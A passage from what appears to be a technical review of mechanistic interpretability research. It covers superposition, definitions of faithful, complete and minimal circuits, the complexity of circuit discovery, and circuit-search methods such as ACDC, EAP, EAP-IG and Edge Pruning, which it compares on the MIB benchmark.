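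Researchers have since built by hand multilayer networks that compute in superposition, but it is still unclear how to treat a feature that appears in several layers of a trained network. According to Shi and colleagues, the layers may represent the feature jointly, or one layer may produce it and later ones amplify it. In the second case, a circuit that counts each appearance as a separate unit would be larger than necessary. We also cannot find the network's capacity by adding the widths of its layers, since each layer's activations depend on those of earlier layers.

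Giving a network enough neurons might avoid superposition. Nanda asked whether superposition would go away in a small language model with 100 neurons per dimension of the residual stream, instead of the usual four, or whether the model would learn very rare features that share neurons too. Shi and colleagues still list eliminating superposition as an open problem, and know of no method that even reduces it without making the network less capable.

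### How to search

Nanda's next problem is to fully reverse engineer a feature whose neurons are known, explaining how the model computes it and how it handles alternating and simultaneous interference. He also asked whether any real model handles simultaneous interference, since toy models mostly fail to.

He also suggested training a probe for a simple property, such as whether a token is a number, and seeing how many neurons the probe needs. It is hard to decide how confident to be that the probe has found the representation the model uses. A successful probe is weak evidence by itself because random layers make many ANDs readable.

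Searching by intervention has its own difficulties. Networks can have backup components that take over when another is ablated. Sharkey and colleagues list these among the things that circuit-finding algorithms handle badly. Nanda warned of the opposite problem, in which a component needs two inputs and the researcher changes only one. Suppose a computation depends on two parts, and we either remove one part from a run where both are present or restore one part to a run where both are missing:

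| | Remove one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts are needed | the output is lost | no effect |
| Either part is enough | no effect | the output returns |

Each kind of experiment misses one of the two arrangements. A search that only removes parts will overlook redundant ones, which superposition can make common.

Computation time is another obstacle, because each intervention requires running the model again. Faster methods use gradients to estimate many effects at once, but a gradient gives only the slope at the current activation. For example, if a neuron's activation is ReLU(x − 1) and x is 3, the slope is 1, so the gradient estimate for setting x to zero is a drop of 3. The actual drop is 2, from 2 to 0. Sharkey and colleagues think it is unclear whether even improved versions of these estimates are good enough.

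Automated methods can find the components that matter for a chosen task, but they do not yet explain what each component does. Nanda thought it might be too early to focus on automation when researchers had only about three well-understood circuits in real language models, and suggested waiting until they had at least twenty varied ones. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are easy to study, which makes finding circuits look easier than it is.

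Knowing what kind of computation training produces would help researchers know what to expect from a circuit search. Shi and colleagues ask whether training produces computation in superposition, since no theorem guarantees that it will reach the hand-built solutions. They propose training networks on a range of tasks, using losses that raise the error to different powers, and measuring the error on each feature. If some tasks lead to computation in superposition even with squared error, the choice of power cannot fully explain why it occurs.

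### How to test the result

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers can easily find a plausible explanation for an arbitrary direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Some convincing interpretations later turned out to be false, and different groups have explained the same behaviour in different ways. Proper testing also takes a lot of time and skilled work.

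The researchers' basic requirement is that an explanation should predict the network's behaviour, including after an intervention. This does not settle which intervention to use, and they report that measured faithfulness can change with the kind of ablation. They set a higher standard for practical use, where an interpretability method should compete with other methods on real tasks that its developers did not handpick.

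Nanda asked what it would mean to have truly understood a circuit. One of his projects was to take well-understood circuits and look for general measurements that would confirm or refute that each was a true circuit. Such measurements would be easier to trust if they worked on a network whose mechanism was known in advance. Researchers can build one by translating a simple program into weights. However, Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on toy models may not carry over to the networks that matter for safety. The field has also not agreed on a standard network to study, as geneticists did when they settled on the fruit fly.

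Shi and colleagues would like a *trained* network with a known list of features. Networks that play board games come closest, because the rules provide a partial list of properties that should matter. Researchers would first have to establish which of these properties the network represents and rule out that it relies on superficial cues. They could then check whether a method finds the right directions and whether these are active on the right inputs. If random directions, used as a control, scored as well as the learned ones, either the method or the score would be flawed.

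Shi and colleagues propose a similar control for replacement models, in which sparse components learn to imitate the network's layers so that researchers can trace a circuit through them. These models leave part of the computation unexplained. Researchers add that part back as an error term, which can make the replacement agree exactly with the original on a given prompt, so the agreement is weak evidence about the explained part. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing the learned components with random ones that reconstruct the activations equally well, to see which better predict the effects of new interventions. They found no independent audit of this kind for attribution graphs.

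Their remaining question about testing is whether a good reconstruction keeps the part of the activations that affects behaviour. If 5% of the variance in a layer's activations carries everything that matters for a task, a reconstruction could capture the other 95% and miss the computation completely. To find out how often something like this happens, researchers would have to put reconstructions of different quality into the network and measure both the network's behaviour and the reconstruction error.

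## Deciding what counts as a minimal circuit

A minimal circuit passes some test that it would fail if it were smaller, so researchers have to define the test before they search. They choose a behaviour, a set of inputs, a measure of the output, a maximum error, and the values that replace the activations of removed units. Each choice can change which circuit they find.

### Setting up the test

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) spelled out these choices in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary" and not "John". They built the input sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

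The output measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because such a sentence can continue in other ways. A circuit for the logit difference only has to distinguish the two names, whereas a circuit for the probability would also have to include whatever makes a name likely to come next.

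Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads scored within 0.46 of the full model, keeping 87% of its performance. The circuit would be acceptable with an error tolerance of 15% but not 10%. The count of 26 excludes the MLP layers, which they left running throughout. The model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

The values that replace a removed unit's activation need the most thought. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later units may depend on the removed unit's usual activation as a constant. Wang and colleagues used averages, which keep whatever is the same in all the sentences and remove whatever varies. The result depends on which sentences are averaged. Every sentence in the task contains one name twice, so an average over those sentences would preserve the repetition, and heads that detect it could seem unnecessary. To avoid this, they averaged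 over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example in which whether neurons seem to matter depends on what replaces their activations. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly changed between questions. They typically deviated from their average by 0.12, compared with a size of about 2.5. So these neurons supply a constant that the answer depends on, and there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city. They belong in a circuit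 that explains how the model can answer such questions at all, but not in one that explains why it chose Paris over Stockholm.

Researchers must also decide whether to select units or the connections between them. A search may select one of a head's many outgoing connections, but if the test then keeps all of them, it tests a larger circuit than the search found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models and found that keeping all the connections instead of only the selected ones raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

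### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let M be the full model, C a circuit and K a set of units that we remove. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the units in C work normally, and C∖K for the circuit without K. Wang and colleagues gave exact definitions of the three usual criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for *every* set K of units in C.
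- **Minimality:** for every unit v in C, there is *some* set K of other units in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the model when we remove the same units from both. It is minimal if removing any one of its units changes its behavior, though for some units the change may appear only after we have removed others.

For example, suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and its output appears if A is present or if B and C are both present. A set of units is sufficient if it produces the output by itself, so every set that contains A is sufficient, and so is {B, C}. The smallest sufficient circuit is {A}, but {B, C} is also minimal in the ordinary sense, because neither B nor C is sufficient alone.

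A unit is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains it. Since the sufficient circuits {A} and {B, C} share no units, no single unit is necessary. To stop the output, we have to disable both circuits, and the smallest sets that do so are {A, B} and {A, C}. Every sufficient circuit therefore contains at least one member of {A, B} and at least one member of {A, C}.

All five sufficient circuits are faithful, but they differ in other ways:

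| Circuit | Complete | Minimal by Wang and colleagues' criterion | No smaller part is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | no | yes | yes |
| {B, C} | no | yes | yes |
| {A, B} | no | no | no |
| {A, C} | no | no | no |
| {A, B, C} | yes | yes | no |

The circuit {A} is incomplete because removing A leaves it empty, while the full network still produces the output through B and C. The full set passes Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion even though A alone would be enough. B makes no difference while A is present, but the output depends on B once A is removed. Their criterion therefore rejects only units that make no difference whichever others are removed, and together with completeness it selects every unit the network can use for the task. Most later researchers who look for a small circuit want something closer to {A}.

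The right choice depends on the purpose. {A} is enough to reproduce the output. Disabling the behaviour requires {A, B} or {A, C}, and predicting the effect of any combination of removals requires all three units.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output, yet when Wang and colleagues removed all of them, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out these backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but it did worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

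A full test of completeness would have to cover every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead built K one head at a time, looking for sets that made the circuit and the model differ. The largest difference they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. To test minimality, they checked that each head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score for some choice of K. Every head passed, which rules out heads that do nothing, but the 1% threshold is low.

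None of these criteria requires a circuit to be specific to one computation, so the six shared neurons in the earlier 50-neuron example could still meet them all.

### How hard the search is

With three units, we can check all eight subsets. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to check. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether a faster method exists. They studied networks of ordinary ReLU neurons, treating each neuron as a unit, and distinguished circuits that match the network on a given input from circuits that match it on every possible input.

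| Task | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit below a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Find a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |

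Computer scientists generally consider a problem feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. In an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, here by running the circuit once. But no method finds an answer in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. When the circuit has to match on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because one run tests only one input. The problem is then in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

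The proof for a single input turns a well-known hard problem into a circuit search. Suppose we want to know whether a large group of people includes five who all know each other. We build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are in the circuit, and the output is 1 only if at least ten pair neurons are active. Five people form ten pairs, so a circuit of 17 neurons (five people, ten pairs, one input and one output) can output 1 only if those five all know each other. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore find such groups quickly, which no known method can do.

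This network has only four layers and small weights, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the problem stays hard when the circuit is small. Approximation doesn't help much either, because under similar assumptions no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest size as we like by running longer. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem that has good solvers, but they can't do this when the circuit has to match the network on every input.

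These results are about the worst case. Trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Redundancy could help, since a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many, but the researcher would then have more competing explanations to choose from.

As a practical alternative, they suggest settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and includes at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. To find one, we can list the neurons in some order and imagine removing them one after another. The network works at the start and fails once nothing is left, so at some step it goes from working to failing. The neuron removed at that step is a breaking point, and the circuit just before its removal is quasi-minimal. We can find such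 a step by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons.

In the three-unit example, if we remove B and then A, the output is preserved after the first removal and lost after the second, so the result is {A, C} with A as the breaking point. The method does not detect that C is unnecessary. A quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of unnecessary units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common pruning methods, which remove a component whenever the output barely changes, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why those methods produce interesting circuits that are often larger than necessary.

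### From one breaking point to the smallest circuit

There are stronger kinds of minimality than this. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six units compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six with ⊕, so equal terms cancel and the output is x₂.

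| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular unit breaks it | units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one unit breaks it | units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of units breaks it | units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller sufficient circuit exists | unit 1 |

Unit 1 computes x₂, and units 2 and 3 both compute x₁. Dropping any one of the three gives the wrong output, but dropping units 2 and 3 together leaves x₂, which is correct. A search that tries removing one unit at a time would therefore keep all three, even though unit 1 is enough.

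This cannot happen if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, we can go through the units once, removing each one the circuit can do without, and the result is always subset-minimal, though not always the smallest. The test in the A-or-(B-and-C) example is monotonic, and trying to remove A first leaves {B, C}, while trying B or C first leaves {A}. The test in the toy network is not monotonic, because unit 1 passes alone but fails when we add unit 2. Ordinary tests of language models can also be non-monotonic, since adding a head that works against the right answer may push a good circuit outside the permitted error.

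Hadad and colleagues found conditions under which a test is monotonic, based on two kinds of robustness. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's for every input in a continuous range, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given image. It is patching-robust if its output stays within δ for any values of the removed units that some input in a range could produce. If the test requires both, and the range for the removed units includes the range for the inputs, adding a unit should not make a passing circuit fail. The added unit now computes its own value, and the circuit's output already stayed within δ when the unit was set to that value.

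The proof also assumes that any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. This may be unrealistic in a network that computes in superposition. For example, the assumption fails if two neurons help represent the same feature and always rise and fall together, because no input makes one high and the other low.

Trying out sample inputs cannot establish robustness, because a continuous range has infinitely many points. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network and have the program prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. They applied this to vision networks that researchers commonly use to benchmark such programs. For input-robustness, removed units were set to zero, and each search started from the full network and tried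 to remove one unit at a time:

| Images | Average size, tested on samples | Average size, proved | Sample-tested circuits that were robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
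| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were 2% to 26% larger than those from the sample-based search, and all of them were robust. The sample-based search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the range. A circuit can therefore look minimal just because the test was too easy. With patching-robustness, circuits for the small photographs had about 66 filters (sets of weights that the network applies at every position in an image) and took 90 minutes each. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs are still limited for state-of-the-art models, so the guarantees do not yet extend to large language models.

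One method finds the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are sets of units whose removal makes the full network fail the test. If the test is monotonic, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. In the three-unit example, removing any one unit doesn't stop the output, so no single unit is a blocking set. Among the pairs, {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets, and the smallest set that shares a member with both is {A}. We test {A} and find that it works, so we know that nothing smaller can. If {A} had failed, we would still have learned that every sufficient circuit has at least one unit.

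Finding the smallest set that shares a unit with every blocking set is also an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often solve it. Finding the blocking sets can be harder. A network with 100 units has 161,700 sets of three, and one with 10,000 units has about 167 billion. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three. Even so, some of the circuits they found by removing one unit at a time matched the lower bound on size, which proves that they were the smallest possible.

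Superposition makes this method require more work because it spreads a computation over many neurons. In the earlier case, where any four of a feature's six neurons are enough, removing any three blocks the feature. The smallest set containing at least one neuron from each of the 20 possible trios has four neurons, which is the number the feature needs. But if a feature has 25 neurons and needs 13 of them, each minimal blocking set also has 13 neurons, so a search limited to sets of at most three would find none of them.

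### Several circuits for one behaviour

The smallest circuit need not be unique. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria lead to only one explanation. They trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several circuits could meet the criteria at once, as could several interpretations and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network.

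One circuit can have several interpretations because we choose what its activations mean. Suppose a neuron is active only when both of its inputs are active. If "active" means true, the neuron computes AND. If "active" means false, its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same neuron computes OR.

It was less clear whether this would matter in language models, which are not built with a list of candidate circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the model has to repeat part of a sequence. They divided the tokens into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed group as a control. From each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per group, or 75 in total. The circuits for different groups had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences do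 not by themselves show that the models handle rare tokens in a special way.

But the connections that seemed specific to one group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one group gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure does not prove a difference in mechanism. They also tested their method on small transformers trained to follow two rules that used different components, and it detected the difference.

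They suggest running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This makes sense when the alternatives have many connections in common, as they did here. It would be less useful for {A} and {B, C}, which share nothing, because the result would depend on which circuit the search found more often. Their circuits also consist of connections between whole heads and layers, so this comparison would miss cases where two inputs use different features inside the same head.

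Yavuz looked for alternatives among individual neurons. The company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. Yavuz gave three smaller models similar two-step questions and selected 12 neurons for each question. Replacing their activations with those from the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For *The Lion King*, four, seven or eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

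These results show that the selected groups were usually larger than necessary, but they do not show that the models had two separate circuits for the same computation. Changing an answer is more like blocking a circuit than reproducing one. If an output needs two units together, interfering with either can change it, even though there is only one circuit. The neurons' effects were also nearly additive. If each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 and the lead is just under 3, any three of them will reverse the answer, so the 12 can be split into four separate trios that each reverse it. Consistent with this explanation, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 and in only 4 of 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

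*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and examines the practical problems this causes when someone submits one as evidence. It borrows a remedy from statistics, where some researchers report their results under every defensible way of processing the data, not just one. For a circuit, this would mean repeating the search with other reasonable inputs, measures and replacement values, and reporting which units remain in the circuit.

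*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It argues that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. In the same way, a researcher may choose {A} to reproduce an output and {A, B} to stop it. But explanations are not all equally good, because some lead to false predictions. A researcher who has found only {A} may expect removing A to stop the output, but B and C will keep producing it.

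## Searching among attention heads, neurons and their connections

No known method quickly finds the smallest circuit in every network, so researchers who study language models use faster searches that may miss it. The most direct approach searches among the network's own parts, usually attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. Researchers don't first have to work out which features the model represents. The drawback is that a single head or connection may carry many features.

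### Setting up the search

Researchers first represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Because the residual stream is a running total, a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each term counts as one connection. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer can read from 144 sources, which are the token embedding (the vector that each token starts as) and the 13 nodes in each of the 11 earlier layers. The head has three separate inputs, which determine what it looks for, which tokens match, and what it copies from those tokens. Each input can read from all 144 sources, so the head has 432 incoming connections. The whole model has 32,491 connections, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

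The next step is to choose pairs of inputs. A clean input produces the behaviour, and a corrupted input is similar but calls for a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To remove a connection, researchers run the model on the clean input but give that connection the value it has on the corrupted one. Let zᵤ be the output of node u in the current run and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted input, and let iᵤᵥ be 1 if the circuit includes the connection from u to v and 0 if it doesn't. Node v then receives

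Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ ]

The model behaves normally if the circuit includes every connection, and as if it had read "key" if the circuit includes none. A small circuit is faithful if the model still prefers "are" when every connection outside the circuit carries its value for "key".

The pairs largely determine what the search can find. Both sentences contain "on the cabinet", so a connection that carries only information about those words has the same value in both runs, and the search will discard it. Making suitable pairs can take some work in other domains. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) search for circuits in image models and corrupt each picture by cutting out the relevant object and painting over the gap.

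### Removing connections one at a time

Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, through long series of such replacements. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing each node's incoming connections one at a time. After each removal, it measures the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. The divergence is 0 when both give every token the same probability, and it grows as they differ. If the removal raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the connection out; otherwise it puts the connection back.

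One test of ACDC used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in their circuit.

In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC's result changed with the order in which it removed connections. The algorithm also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. In the indirect object task, it never recovered these heads when it used the logit difference as its measure, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when it used the KL divergence.

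Another weakness is that the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, which matters especially when many neurons share a computation. Suppose 25 neurons jointly compute one feature, as in the earlier example with ANDs, and removing each one raises the divergence by 0.04. With τ at 0.05, every removal is acceptable, so ACDC removes all 25 neurons and loses the feature. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, describes a version of ACDC that compares each trial with the full model, which would stop the removals once the total error reached the tolerance.

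ACDC is also slow because it needs a separate run for every connection, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every connection in the graph. If L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of removing the connection from u to v is

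change in L ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The first factor is the change in what the connection carries. The second is the gradient, which gives the response of L to a small change in v's input. For example, suppose node u outputs (3, 1) on the clean input and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at v is (0.5, −0.2). The change is (−2, 1), and the estimate is

(−2)(0.5) + (1)(−0.2) = −1.2

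So removing this connection should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

All connections out of u have the same first factor, and all connections into v have the same gradient, so 157 output changes and 445 gradients are enough to estimate the effects of all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Computing these changes and gradients takes one run on each input of a pair and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training. EAP averages the estimates over many pairs and keeps the connections whose averages have the largest absolute values.

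The estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes code documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects that Syed and colleagues measured by replacing the activations. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did. Those circuits are an imperfect standard because they may include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

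Syed and colleagues got better results when they ran EAP first and then applied ACDC to the remaining connections. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, researchers commonly follow much the same procedure, ranking the connections with fast estimates and then confirming the important ones by intervention.

EAP misses a connection's effect entirely when the gradient is zero. Suppose L equals x, the value on a connection, until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. If x is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, removing the connection lowers L from 1 to 0. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates that the connection has no effect.

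Hanna and colleagues corrected this error with a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. With m steps, the estimate becomes

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v)

where k runs from 1 to m, and step k uses an input that is k/m of the way from the corrupted to the clean one. In the example, five steps put x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4, so the estimated change is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The true change is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. In a language model, the method blends the token embeddings of the two sentences and runs the whole model on each blend. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice.

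EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, which EAP cannot. EAP takes its gradients at the unmodified model, whose divergence from itself is zero. Because zero is the lowest possible value, every gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both used the task's own measure. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP scored the connection between the token embedding and the first MLP layer too low. Without that connection, even a circuit with hundreds of others did not work. When they removed nodes with no input or no output from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 connections, nothing was left. Yet EAP's circuits usually shared many heads with circuits found by hand, so having most of the right parts is not enough to make a circuit faithful.

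Replacing activations exactly does not always produce a better circuit than an approximation such as EAP-IG. In a task where the model had to name a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, but circuits based on exact replacement did not reach full faithfulness. Exact replacement tests each connection separately, so it misses the combined effect of removing thousands of them.

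### Learning which connections to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search as a training problem. It replaces each iᵤᵥ in the formula for a node's input with a mask, which can be any number from 0 to 1. A mask of 0.7 means that the connection carries 70% of its clean value and 30% of its corrupted value. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence low and remove a target share of the connections. The method adds random noise to the masks, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which pushes most masks towards 0 or 1. After training, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the connections with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

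Edge Pruning adjusts all the masks together, so it can account for how connections interact. It needs more memory than ordinary training because it stores every node's output separately instead of adding the outputs into one residual stream.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each kept about 3.4% of the connections:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
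|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. Unlike most earlier researchers, they tested the circuits on examples they had not used in the search. The comparison does not include EAP-IG, which appeared in the same year.

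They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, using 32 high-end processors. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. But the circuit gave the same answer as the model in only 90% of cases. Each answered some expressions correctly that the other got wrong, so the similar accuracy makes the circuit look more faithful to the model than it is.

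### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

For years, researchers tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to fix this. Its circuit track uses four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every method uses the same pairs of inputs, and some of the test data is private.

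They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. The value is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the empty one and 1 for a circuit that matches the model. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, and two measures summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance, CMD, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits fail completely until they include 10% of the connections and match the model from then on, its CPR is 0.9 and its CMD is 0.1.

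The two measures suit different purposes. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Leaving them out raises the circuit's CPR, but it also raises its CMD because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

Here are some CMD scores, including one from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, organised around the benchmark:

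| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact replacement | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
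| EAP for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Best CMD entry in the competition | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The learned masks come from uniform gradient sampling, not from Edge Pruning. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best overall. Selecting whole nodes gave poor results, probably because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large. Exact replacement did badly on Qwen, possibly because it was so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

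The team with the best CMD in the competition noticed that EAP-IG sometimes gave a connection a positive effect in one sample of the data and a negative effect in another. They filtered out such connections, balanced the numbers of helpful and harmful ones, and used an optimisation program to choose the final set. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and reached the highest CPR on some tasks. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Averaged over all sizes, its circuits favoured the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the model did, so they describe the model poorly even though they perform the task well.

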